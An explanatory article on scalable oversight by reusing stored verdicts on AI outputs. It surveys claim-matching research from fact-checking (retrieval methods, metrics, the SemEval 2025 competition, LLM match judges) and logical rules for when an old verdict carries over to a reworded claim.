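# Reusing Earlier Verified Judgments to Oversee AI Outputs

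## What does it mean to reuse an earlier verdict on an AI's output?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose outputs people cannot check one by one or unaided. Careful checking takes a lot of time, and one way to do less of it is to keep the results of past checks and look them up when a similar output appears. Suppose an AI assistant, drafting a leaflet for a health agency, writes that a daily dose of vitamin D halves the risk of catching flu. A month ago, a careful judge spent an afternoon reviewing the medical trials and rejected the sentence "People who take vitamin D every day get influenza half as often." The words differ, but the claim seems to be the same. The agency's overseer can have the claim checked again or reuse the earlier verdict.

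A *verdict* is a recorded decision about a claim or output, such as true, false, acceptable or unacceptable, that someone reached by a careful check. The *judge* is the person or model that decides, and a *verdict store* is a searchable collection of past claims or outputs with their verdicts. For example, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, keeps a catalogue of provably false claims and uses it to test chatbots, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). For the January 2026 edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard put 10 false claims to 11 leading chatbots, which repeated them more than 28 percent of the time. So AI systems do produce claims that somebody has already settled, but this test doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use, because NewsGuard picked the claims and built its prompts around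 them.

### Where reuse fits in oversight

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the problem of scalable oversight as whether an overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system using far fewer resources than the system uses. Both the volume and the difficulty of the work are obstacles. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) single out tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that many research tasks are like this, and more checking by the same people does not remove the flaw.

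Most proposals try to get a better or cheaper judgment out of each check:

- In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct and a human judges the outcome, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) summarises it.
- Task decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the example of iterated amplification, which combines the answers to the easier questions into a training signal for the hard one.
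- Model judges are language models with instructions on how to grade an output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces their spread to the cost of collecting human preferences.

Reusing verdicts reduces the number of judgments that anyone has to make, but it doesn't improve any single judgment. An overseer can combine it with any method of judging outputs, storing the outcome of a debate or the opinion of an expert. The overseer then also stores any errors in those verdicts.

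### From a new claim to an old verdict

The process begins with writing the claim down. A leaflet contains dozens of assertions, some spread over several sentences or dependent on a pronoun, and a person or a model has to turn each into a statement that makes sense alone. Skipping this kind of preparation can make the judgments less accurate. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that moderates posts by looking up past decisions. A model first condenses each post into a few quoted passages, a core claim, a topic, a subtopic and a type of expression. When the researchers searched with the raw text of posts instead, precision on unsafe posts (the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag) dropped from 87.7 to 67.4 percent.

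To search its stored cases, the system next converts the claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A fast *retriever* compares the claim's embedding with the stored ones and selects candidates. Many systems then use a *reranker*, a slower model that puts the candidates in better order. CaseLaw has no reranker and takes the 16 nearest of its 40,000 stored cases.

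A near neighbour may still fail to settle the claim. "A daily dose of vitamin D halves the risk of flu in people with a severe deficiency" shares most of its words with the rejected sentence, but could be true. A person or program therefore has to decide whether the candidate answers the new claim. *Claim matching* includes both the search and this decision, and means finding an already checked claim that helps to settle a new one. The test that takes the least computation is a threshold on similarity. Lu and colleagues give every stored case its own threshold, and set it higher where the offence in the original post was only implicit, because such cases are more likely to match innocent posts by accident.

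The overseer then has three options. If the match is good enough, the overseer can reuse the old verdict without further work. If the match is close but doubtful, the overseer can show the old case to a judge as a *precedent*, which the judge may follow or set aside. If nothing fits, the overseer gets a fresh judgment and stores the result. CaseLaw reuses old verdicts directly where it can. Each retrieved case that clears its threshold counts as one vote, the label with the most votes wins, and a post with no eligible case goes to a human reviewer. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system at Meta that uses precedents instead. The system retrieves the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones, each with a label and an explanation, and a language model reads them before it classifies the new prompt.

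### Repeats, rewordings and analogies

The word "reuse" covers three different things. The easiest is applying a verdict to an exact repeat, since a computer can compare two texts character by character. Even then, identical words can make different claims. For example, "unemployment fell last year" refers to 2023 if written in 2024, but to 2024 if written in 2025.

The vitamin D sentences make the same claim in different words. Reusing the verdict here depends on judging that two sentences mean the same thing, and that judgment can be wrong. A *semantic cache* takes this risk when it automatically answers a new query with the stored answer to a similar earlier one. In *paraphrase drift*, each version of a claim may be close to the one before it, but small changes in wording add up until the match is lost or the meaning has changed.

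An earlier verdict can also help someone judge a different claim by analogy. Suppose the assistant writes that zinc lozenges halve the length of a cold. The vitamin D verdict does not settle this, but if the judge rejected the vitamin D claim because it rested on one small trial, the same objection may apply. The useful part of the record is the reason, so a store that holds only "true" and "false" is of little help. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges that work in several steps, describes a loose version of this called "experience memory", in which past evaluations become collections of known failures or templates for criticism for use in later cases. The survey also treats one earlier judge with a memory as a cautionary example, because tests of its components suggested that the memory had limited benefit and might spread errors.

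CaseLaw also works mostly by analogy, but in a limited way. Past cases include written rationales for auditors, but it decides by a vote based only on their labels. Averaged over four levels of risk, its precision was 84.6 percent and its recall (the share of posts at a given level that it correctly placed there) was 83.9 percent. That is good for moderation but would be poor for settling facts. The result also depended on having many precedents. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8 to 64.0 with 1,000 cases instead of 40,000.

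### Wasted checks and wrong answers

A *missed match* occurs when a stored verdict would settle a new claim but the system does not find or use it. If unmatched claims go to a judge, the overseer pays for a second check and, with luck, gets the same answer. This costs money but causes no error. If the overseer lets unmatched outputs through unchecked, a claim already judged false may be published.

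The other failures cause errors directly. In a *false match*, the overseer applies a stored verdict to a claim the verdict doesn't settle, as when it strikes out the true sentence about people with a severe deficiency. A *stale verdict* was right when the judge recorded it but no longer is, perhaps because a large new trial has come out. Other verdicts were wrong when recorded, for example because the judge misread a table. A stricter matching rule reduces false matches but misses more real ones, so the overseer makes fewer errors but repeats more checks. It doesn't help with stale or mistaken verdicts, because the stored verdict is at fault even when it matches the claim perfectly.

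A large store of verdicts will almost inevitably contain some mistakes. CaseLaw's moderators admit a batch of new cases once reviewers agree with at least 95 percent of the labels in a sample. Across 40,000 cases, that standard would allow up to about 2,000 labels that a reviewer would dispute. When a bad verdict is reused, it spoils every decision that relies on it rather than just one. If ten outputs pass because of the same stored verdict, they have had only one check between them. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related concern about safety research by AI systems, where people may combine pieces of evidence as if they were independent when they share the same hidden mistakes.

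### Looking up a judgment or training on it

A more familiar way to reuse past human judgments is to train a *reward model* on them. The model learns to predict how a judge would score a new output, and developers use its scores to train other AI systems. One large advantage of a reward model over a verdict store is that it can score any output, including one unlike any that a human has judged, while a lookup in the store returns nothing if it finds no match.

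A lookup is easier to correct than a reward model. If the vitamin D verdict turns out to be wrong, someone can find the entry, read the reason, and change it, and the next search will return the corrected version. In a reward model, the effect of the same judgment is spread across millions of numerical weights. Even estimating how much one piece of feedback mattered requires special statistical tools, such as those in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), and removing its effect usually requires more training. Chen and colleagues estimate that changing their library takes minutes to hours, while retraining a model takes several days to weeks. In one test, their classifier scored 0.229 on an unfamiliar collection of prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they added new examples to the library without changing the model, the score rose to 0.791. The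 new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the gain shows how much a library can help once it covers the kind of case being judged.

Lu and colleagues tested correction on a larger scale. They introduced new exemptions into a moderation policy, which changed the right label for 10,000 of their 50,000 posts, and updated the affected cases in the library. CaseLaw's average precision and recall fell only to 82.9 and 82.8 percent, while those of a model fine-tuned on labelled posts fell from 77.2 and 76.6 percent to 65.1 and 65.6. It is unclear whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels. If they did not, the gap mainly measures the effect of not retraining. More surprisingly, Class-RAG, a comparison system that also draws on an editable library, fell to about 66 percent on both measures. One possible reason is that a trained classifier makes its final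 decision, and that classifier may still have reflected the old policy.

An auditor can see which old case the system used and judge whether it fits. It is much harder to see why the retriever didn't return a better one, because that depends on distances between lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

### Stored human answers in early oversight research

The idea has a precursor in the work of Ought, a San Francisco research non-profit that studied *factored cognition*. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines this as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The same task is then likely to come up more than once. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, published in March 2018, proposes saving every response from a human worker and checking the saved table before asking a worker again. It also mentions software that would learn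 when two questions in ordinary language probably mean the same thing, which is essentially claim matching.

Ought's *Patchwork*, a prototype from 2018, stored what a person did in each situation and repeated the action when the situation recurred. It relied on the strong assumption that a person who sees the same thing will always do the same thing. It also needed the situations to be identical. Its developers expected substantially fewer matches if the screen also showed the remaining work budget, because otherwise equal situations with different budgets would count as different. One remedy they considered was to round the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten.

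A successor called Affable shows how far exact reuse can go under ideal conditions. Ought (2018) reported that the engineer Derek Elkins worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for computation. The stored steps were then enough to evaluate every later expression automatically, which Elkins confirmed by reading them as code. The conditions were ideal because formal rules do not age or leave room for opinion. Ought expected less from reuse on less orderly material. Its *Networks of Workspaces* calls caching an easy way to reduce human labour, but warns that without a further layer of reasoning it could never fully automate responses in new contexts.

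Ought's 2018 experiments with human participants ran on separate apps that had no such automation, and its accounts of the later experiments describe fresh judgments. Making these judgments took a lot of work. In an extreme case from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), 22 people completed 195 assignments on a single question over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought (2020) describes the next experiment, which gathered 2,722 judgments on short arguments about film reviews. Participants disagreed widely about whether the same step was sound, which casts doubt on Patchwork's assumption. If one participant's answer had been stored, every later user would have received only one of many differing opinions. Ought had at least four people judge each step and combined their answers. A verdict store for questions of this kind would need to do something similar, which would take several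 times the work per entry.

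## How do fact-checkers find an earlier verdict, and how often do they succeed?

Most research on claim matching comes from fact-checking, where claims often recur because rumours resurface on social media and politicians repeat themselves. Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020), in *That is a Known Lie*, mention one claim that Donald Trump had made more than 80 times.

During India's 2021 state elections, six fact-checking organisations ran tiplines, which are WhatsApp numbers where people can send a suspicious message and ask whether it is true. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, examined 580 of these messages and found that a new check took 2.92 days on average. If the organisation had already checked the claim, the user got the answer immediately. Some users sent the same claim in different words. Speed matters because,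 according to an estimate cited by Shaar and colleagues, more than half of the spread of some viral claims happens within ten minutes of posting.

Many fact-checkers publish their verdicts in ClaimReview, a shared format that search engines and social platforms can read. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the ClaimReview database holds over 250,000 claims. In a sample of 214,646 of them, fact-checkers had rated 76.3 percent false or misleading, 19.4 percent unclear and 4.3 percent true. An overseer could use a database like this to catch familiar falsehoods but could rarely use it to confirm a true statement. The imbalance also makes false matches more harmful, because a wrongly matched claim will usually be marked false.

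### What counts as a match

Shaar and colleagues defined the task as ranking a set of verified claims so that every claim that can help verify a new one, or part of it, comes above all those that cannot. Helpful claims include more than paraphrases. For example, the new claim "Hillary wants to give amnesty", from a 2016 presidential debate, is matched to an entry at the fact-checking site PolitiFact about whether Hillary Clinton wanted open borders. That article helps a reader assess the new claim, but its verdict alone would not settle it. Another debate sentence, about Donald Trump and Libya, contains two assertions, each with its own PolitiFact entry.

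*Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) uses a looser definition, counting two claims as matching if the same evidence can settle both. By this definition, "the sky is blue" matches "the sky is red". The match is useful to a fact-checker who reads the old article, but a program that copied the old verdict would get the new claim wrong. Even a system that matched claims perfectly by this definition would therefore need a way to tell whether the two claims agree.

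To test their approach, Shaar and colleagues collected two sets of examples:

- The PolitiFact set has 768 pairs of a politician's statement and an earlier fact-check, taken from PolitiFact's reports on 78 speeches, debates and similar events. The system had to search 16,636 verified claims.
- The Snopes set pairs 1,000 tweets with articles from Snopes, a site that checks rumours and urban legends. Here the system searched 10,396 verified claims.

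They relied on the fact-checkers' own links to identify matches and did not write a formal test. They examined 100 of the PolitiFact pairs by hand and judged that simple text comparison would miss 48.

### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose that an overseer searches for the sentence about vitamin D and flu, and that the store contains exactly two entries that would help to verify it. The search returns this list:

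| Rank | Stored claim | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vitamin C prevents colds | No |
| 2 | People who take vitamin D every day get influenza half as often | Yes |
| 3 | Vitamin D cures COVID-19 | No |
| 4 | Flu vaccines give people the flu | No |
| 5 | Vitamin D pills cut winter flu cases by 50 percent | Yes |

*Success@k* is 1 if at least one of the first *k* results is useful, and 0 otherwise. Here success@1 is 0 and success@5 is 1. The average over many searches is the share of searches with a useful result in the first *k* places.

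The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first useful result, so here it is 1/2. *Mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, is the average of these values over all searches. If a second search had a useful result in first place, the MRR for the two would be (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

*Average precision* takes every useful entry into account. At each useful result, one calculates the share of results so far that are useful, then adds these shares and divides by the number of useful entries in the store. The first useful result gives 1/2 and the second gives 2/5, so the average precision is (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. *Mean average precision*, or MAP, is the average of this score over searches. If the store held a third useful entry that the search had missed, average precision would fall to 0.9/3 = 0.30, while success@5 and the reciprocal rank would stay the same.

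In the 2020 experiments, keyword search outperformed the best search by embeddings on the PolitiFact set when both had access to the full text of the articles, with a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.565 against 0.517. A reranker that combined the two kinds of score raised the MRR to 0.608. It put a right answer first for 53.5 percent of the test claims and in the top ten for 74.0 percent. The Snopes tweets were easier to match because they shared more words with the stored claims. The best MRR on that set was 0.788, with a right answer first 69.3 percent of the time. The test sets were small, with 154 and 200 pairs, but they showed that matching by words and matching by meaning each find some matches that the other misses.

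### How a modern system searches

Current systems keep this basic design and add better models. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries to a competition in finding earlier fact-checks. Most entries used some combination of the following steps.

The standard keyword search method is BM25, a formula that scores each stored text by the words it shares with the new claim. Rarer words count for more, each repeat of a word adds less, and matches in long texts count for less. BM25 is fast and matches names well, but it treats "flu" and "influenza" as unrelated words.

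**Embedding search.** To compare the new claim's embedding with the stored ones, most systems use *cosine similarity*, which multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

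How much this helps depends on the embedding model. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, tested searches in 20 languages. The best model, Multilingual E5 Large, had an average success@10 of 0.84, against 0.62 for BM25, but the weakest multilingual model scored only 0.63. Embedding searches also handled dates poorly. When the researchers asked in plain English for fact-checks from a certain period, the results shared only 2 percent of their entries with those from an ordinary date filter. An overseer who wants to exclude old verdicts should therefore filter on the recorded date before searching.

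**Contrastive training.** An embedding model trained on general text may place two claims close together because they share a topic. To teach it what a match is, developers show it a batch of correct pairs and adjust it until each post is closer to its own fact-check than to the others in the batch. Write s(i, j) for the cosine similarity between post *i* and fact-check *j*. The training then tries to make this quantity small for every post:

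loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss is close to 0, when the right fact-check scores much higher than the rest. The temperature τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the closest wrong answers.

Most wrong answers in a random batch are unrelated to the post, so the model learns little from them. Developers therefore add *hard negatives*, which are wrong answers that resemble the post. "Vitamin D cures COVID-19" would be a hard negative for the flu claim. The competition team TIFIN India got its best results with 20 hard negatives per post.

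Training of this kind needs many correct pairs, and fact-checkers have linked relatively few. Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdChecked*, looked for more on Twitter, where users often answer a dubious tweet with a link to Snopes. They collected about 330,000 tweet-article pairs, but most were not correct matches. Nearly 63 percent shared very few words, and in a small hand-checked sample from that group, at most 6 percent were correct. The researchers filtered the pairs and gave less weight to those that the model itself rated as doubtful. Even with this noisy data, they improved on the best earlier result on a standard test by two percentage points.

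**Reranking.** An embedding model processes each text separately, so it can miss a small but decisive detail. A reranker processes the new claim and a candidate together, which is too slow for anything but a shortlist. TIFIN India's system retrieved 50 candidates with a small embedding model, then used Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters, to rank them. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) measured the benefit in the related task of finding the scientific papers behind claims on social media. Its full system scored only 64.39 out of 100 on MRR over the first five results, but that was 13.67 points higher than BM25, and the language model accounted for about 10 of those points.

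**Combining rankings.** Keyword search and embedding search score candidates on different scales, so adding the scores makes little sense. *Reciprocal rank fusion* uses only the candidate's position on each list. It adds up 1/(60 + rank) across the lists, where 60 is the customary constant. A candidate ranked 3rd on both lists scores 2/63 = 0.0317, which beats one ranked 1st on one list and 20th on the other, with 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289. Other teams combined the votes of several models, giving more weight to those that had done best in trials.

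### The 2025 competition

The competition used MultiClaim, a 2023 dataset of 28,092 social media posts and 205,751 claims from 142 fact-checking organisations. Its creators followed links from fact-checking articles to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. They kept a link only if there was an explicit sign that the fact-check applied to the post, either an entry in the ClaimReview record or a warning that Facebook or Instagram had put on the post with a link to the fact-check. They checked 100 of the resulting pairs by hand and found no incorrect matches.

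For the final test, Peng and colleagues gathered new posts, published up to March 2024, in the same way. In the single-language part, each of 4,276 posts had a matching claim in its own language, and the stores for the ten languages held 260,880 claims in total. In the part across languages, teams had to match 4,000 posts against one store of 272,447 claims. The score was success@10. Thirty-one teams took part in the final test, and this is how some of them compared with two systems that the organisers ran without any extra training:

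| System | Single-language average | English | Polish | Turkish | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI (winner) | 0.960 | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.859 |
| TIFIN India | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.904 | 0.810 |
| RACAI | 0.938 | 0.900 | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.825 |
| Multilingual E5 Large | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.878 | 0.637 |
| BM25 | 0.812 | 0.750 | 0.732 | 0.790 | 0.603 |

The winner did not submit a paper about its system, so it is unclear why it won. RACAI used a single embedding model with contrastive training and no reranker, yet it equalled TIFIN India in the single-language part and beat it in the cross-language part, which suggests that a long chain of steps is not essential.

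The single-language average makes the task look easier than it is. Teams searched each language separately, and the English store held 145,287 claims, while the Malay store held 686 and the Thai store 583. The winner found a match for every Malay post and 99.5 percent of the Thai ones. All ten languages count equally in the average, so these results raise it. The English score of 0.916 is a better guide to how well search works in a large store.

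The teams did not expect Polish and Turkish, which were absent from the training data. Peng and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that systems still struggle with languages they have not seen. The winner averaged 0.937 on these two languages and 0.966 on the other eight. But BM25, which learns nothing from the training pairs, has a larger gap, with 0.761 on the two and 0.825 on the eight. At least part of the difference must therefore come from the posts or the stores, and an unfamiliar language may lower scores less than it appears to.

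In the cross-language test, more than a third of the pairs had a post and a claim in the same language. The organisers included these so that teams could not ignore every claim in the post's own language. Another 44 percent paired a Hindi post with an English claim. A score of 0.859 is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would match, for example, Thai posts with Portuguese fact-checks, a combination that the test did not include.

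### What success@10 leaves out

Success@10 counts a search as successful if a right claim appears anywhere in the top ten results. That suits a journalist who can skim a short list, but a program that reuses verdicts automatically has to pick the right claim. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is higher when the right claim appears nearer the top. On a set of 1,000 posts in ten languages, Vykopal and colleagues found that Multilingual E5 Large had a success@10 of 0.76 but an MRR of only 0.58.

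A more serious gap for an overseer is that every post in the competition had a known match, so a system could return ten candidates every time without losing points. In practice, many claims will be new, and the right response to those is to return nothing. The competition did not measure how often systems would offer a convincing but wrong match for a new claim. A system with a success@10 of 0.96 could still attach a wrong verdict to most new claims if it always used its best guess.

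The test is probably easier than real reuse because of how the organisers found their pairs. Many pairs consist of a post and the fact-check written about that same post. An overseer needs to recognise later versions of the claim, whose wording may be further from the original.

Other flaws, such as missing labels, lower the scores. The MultiClaim paper reports that a close check of the search results for 87 posts found many correct matches that nobody had labelled. A system that returned one of these would get no credit unless it also found a labelled match. The organisers recovered some of the missing links by inference, which added 3,351 pairs. If two posts shared one fact-check and the first post also had another, they linked the second post to that other fact-check too.

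About 15 percent of the links in MultiClaim depend on something visible in an image or video, so the text alone should not be enough to find them. Yet the winner succeeded on 96 percent of posts in the single-language part. The newer posts may have depended less on images, and the organisers supplied the text that appeared in the images. Systems may also have put the right claim in the top ten because it was about the right topic, without being able to tell whether it matched the post.

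### Asking a language model whether a pair matches

A search returns only candidates, and a language model can then decide whether each one matches. In tests of this decision, false matches lower precision and missed matches lower recall.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, ran a demanding test of this step. They used an embedding model to find candidates for social media posts in 20 languages, and six people labelled 16,000 of the resulting pairs. A fact-checked claim counted as relevant if the post implied it and it could help to verify the post. Only 16 percent of the pairs passed, although all of them had come near the top of a search. The researchers then put the same pairs to seven language models with various prompts. The paper reports how many relevant and irrelevant pairs each model got wrong,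 and the precision figures here follow from those error rates:

| Model and prompt | Recall | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, with a description of the task | 98% | 34% |
| Mistral Large, with a description and ten examples | 81% | 63% |
| Command R+, with neither | 49% | 76% |

Mistral Large had the best balance of any model working in the original languages, but more than a third of the matches it accepted were wrong. The prompt mattered as much as the model. Command R+ missed half of the relevant pairs when the prompt just asked the question, and about a fifth when it described the task.

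The researchers reviewed 420 mistakes and found that about 65 percent came from treating a shared topic as a shared claim. In one case, a post stated that 75 people in a retirement home had been vaccinated and only 9 were still alive. The stored claim was that 70 percent of people in hospital with COVID-19 were fully vaccinated. The model correctly distinguished deaths from hospital admissions, but still accepted the match because both claims cast doubt on the vaccine.

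The models were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Any model's score is also limited because people do not fully agree on what counts as relevant. In a check on the labelling, four of the annotators reached an agreement of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Much higher figures come from easier tests. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga report an F1 score of 97.2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of tweets and Snopes claims. Half of the pairs were true matches. The rest combined a tweet with a different claim from the collection, and most of these probably had little in common. The equal split also raises the score. If half of the pairs in the 20-language test had been relevant, Mistral Large's precision would have been 90 percent instead of 63 at the same error rates. A real store is much harder than either test because nearly all of its entries are irrelevant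 to any given claim.

Even on the easier pairs, small changes in the question's wording had large effects on scores, which ranged from 36.2 to 91.8 percent for Llama 3 8B. With some wordings, the model judged whether the claims were true instead of whether they matched. Models also rejected real matches over small discrepancies. In one pair about speed cameras on two British motorways, the tweet gave a limit of 70 miles per hour and the stored claim gave 72, and Llama answered that they described different events. A fact-checker could use the same article for both, but rejecting the match is reasonable for automatic reuse, since a changed number can change the verdict.

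A stricter definition of a match may help. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific papers that matches its own list of a paper's claims with a reference list. It splits compound statements, then accepts a pair only if both statements express the same proposition under the same conditions. A finding that holds under narrow conditions does not match a broader claim if the missing conditions could affect whether it is true, so this rule would separate the claim about vitamin D in general from the one about people with a severe deficiency. An audit of 600 candidate pairs, including rejected ones, found a precision of 96.4 percent and a recall of 94.1 percent. The setting is favourable, however, because both statements in a pair are about the same paper, so there are only a handful of claims to choose from and the context is never in doubt.

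When a language model makes a yes-or-no decision on each search result, it removes relevant fact-checks as well as irrelevant ones. Vykopal and colleagues gave language models the 50 nearest fact-checks for each post and asked them to keep only the relevant ones. Mistral Large removed 90 percent of the irrelevant candidates but also 15 percent of the relevant ones, and success@10 fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Some of the candidates it kept that were labeled irrelevant in the MultiClaim dataset may have been real matches.

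### Tools for working fact-checkers

Several tools use these methods. The first official WhatsApp tipline in India, in 2019, ran on Check, open-source software from the non-profit Meedan. Google's Fact Check Explorer searches fact-checks in the ClaimReview format, though in 2020 Shaar and colleagues found that it could not handle a long claim. The Kempelen Institute in Slovakia offers Fact-Check Finder, which uses models trained on MultiClaim.

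Some of these tools use simple rules. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a browser tool that compares a text with the Database of Known Fakes, a collection of debunked claims. It searches with only the text's first 100 characters, which stand in for a title and help to avoid distant matches. It shows any result with a score above 40, with a link to the original article, and leaves the decision to the user. A second search compares a larger part of the text with several fact-checking databases.

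Evidence from real use is mostly about speed and satisfaction. The tipline figures show that a stored answer can save a user about three days, but not how often it was the right answer. They also show that many incoming messages have no verdict to find. In about 66 percent of the messages that Shahi and Hale examined, including one that asked for the capital of India, fact-checkers replied that the message was out of scope, inconclusive or in need of more detail.

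Vykopal and colleagues tested a web tool that finds earlier fact-checks, summarises them and suggests a verdict. The six testers rated most features between 3.5 and 4 out of 5, but none of them was a professional fact-checker. Five were journalism students and one was an academic. A separate test without users gives some idea of how reliable the suggested verdicts are. The best model, given the retrieved fact-checks, reached an F1 score of 63 percent, averaged over true, false and unverifiable posts. Llama 3.3, the model in the tool, reached 53 percent.

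In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several fact-checkers described using AI tools to spot claims worth checking, a step that comes before matching them to earlier verdicts. Fact-checkers in poorer regions often could not afford these tools. The British charity Full Fact makes a tool that picks out claims in live debates, and one user had formed a theory of how it chose claims by watching what it flagged.

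## When a claim is reworded, does the old verdict still apply?

Rewording a claim can cause both missed matches and false matches. Whether the old verdict settles the new wording depends mostly on how the two wordings are logically related, and this determines which matches a search should look for.

### Which verdicts carry over

One claim *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. "Vitamin D cuts the risk of flu by 90 percent" entails "vitamin D cuts the risk of flu", but the reverse does not hold. Three rules for reusing a verdict follow:

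- A verdict of false carries over if the new claim entails the old one. If the new claim were true, the old one would have to be true as well, and the judge has already found that it isn't.
- A verdict of true carries over if the old claim entails the new one.
- If the new claim is the exact negation of the old one, the verdict reverses.

A reviewer can also reject a new claim if it is incompatible with one already judged true, or accept it if it follows from the negation of one judged false. Otherwise, the old verdict doesn't settle the new claim, and someone has to check it.

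The health agency's judge rejected the sentence "People who take vitamin D every day get influenza half as often", where "half as often" here means "at most half as often". The table shows what that verdict implies for five new claims, and what a verdict of true would have implied.

| New claim | Relation to the old claim | If the old claim is false | If the old claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily vitamin D cuts the risk of flu by 90 percent | Stronger | False | Unsettled |
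| Daily vitamin D lowers the risk of flu | Weaker | Unsettled | True |
| Daily vitamin D does not halve the risk of flu | Negation | True | False |
| Daily vitamin D halved the risk of flu last winter | Different period | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Daily vitamin D doubles the risk of flu | Incompatible | Unsettled | False |

The old verdict doesn't settle the claim about last winter, because a supplement could work in most years and fail in one, or fail in most and work in one. A fact that changes while the wording stays the same is a separate problem. The old claim and the claim that vitamin D doubles the risk can both be false, so rejecting one does not confirm the other, even though they look like opposites.

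Since most published fact-checks end in a verdict of false, an overseer would use the first rule most. It makes exaggerations of a debunked claim easy to reject but doesn't help with toned-down versions. If an assistant writes that vitamin D may slightly lower the risk of flu, a fact-check that debunked a stronger claim doesn't settle whether this one is true. When a judge has approved an output, the risk lies instead in exaggeration, because the approval doesn't cover even a slightly stronger claim.

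The rules also work only when the verdict is clear. A judge may reject a claim as false or only as unproven, and the negation of an unproven claim is usually unproven too. A false verdict on a compound claim, such as "vitamin D prevents flu and colds", does not show which part is wrong.

Reported speech causes a similar difficulty, since "the minister said that vitamin D halves the risk of flu" can be true even if the minister was wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that checks claims against evidence and has a rule for this case. If a claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes who spoke, what they said and when. If it does not, the program can replace the verdict with "not enough information". A verdict store could apply the same rule to its matches.

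### Why agreement between two claims is not enough

A simpler test would be to ask whether the old claim agrees or disagrees with the new one, which researchers call its *stance*. In *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers*, Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues (2021) compared this test with the question that matters for reuse, whether the old verdict settles the new claim. They aimed to find every sentence in a transcript that an earlier PolitiFact verdict could settle. From seven political speeches and interviews from 2017 and 2018, with 5,054 sentences, they kept the 700 sentences that contained something worth checking. For each of these, a keyword search returned 15 PolitiFact claims.

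Removing the plainly irrelevant results left 1,694 pairs. Three annotators gave each pair two labels, one for the stance and one for whether the old claim and its rating were enough to call the new sentence true or false. They found a clear stance in 412 pairs but a clear verdict in only 198. Stored verdicts were enough to judge just 125 of the 5,054 sentences, or 2.5 percent, although the keyword search may have missed some matches.

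A verdict on one claim may not settle another, even when the two claims agree. In a 2018 interview, Donald Trump said that the immigration agency ICE was getting members of the gang MS-13 out "by the thousands". PolitiFact had rated an almost identical statement mostly false, so annotators marked the 2018 claim false. PolitiFact had also rated as false his claim to have watched ICE liberate towns from the gang. That verdict does not settle the 2018 claim, since ICE could have removed thousands of members without liberating a town.

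In the same interview, Trump called the Democrats weak on immigration. The search found his earlier statement that the Obama administration's weak policies had allowed MS-13 to form in American cities. PolitiFact had rated that statement false. The stored claim is much more specific than the new one, so its false rating doesn't settle whether the general claim is true, as the rule for weaker claims implies.

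Apparent disagreement between a new claim and a stored one can also mislead. Trump said that the United States had one of the highest business tax rates in the world. The stored claim, made by Barack Obama in 2008, was that loopholes let businesses pay effectively one of the lowest. Both could have been right, since the two men spoke ten years apart and one may have meant the official rate while the other meant what companies actually paid. Even if the claims had conflicted, PolitiFact's half-true rating of Obama's statement would not have settled whether Trump's was true. Only two of the 262 pairs with a half-true rating led to a clear verdict.

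The truth of a claim depends on who makes it, or when, only if it contains words such as "we" or "this year". To handle such words, a verdict store has to keep the speaker and date with each claim, or replace the words with names and dates.

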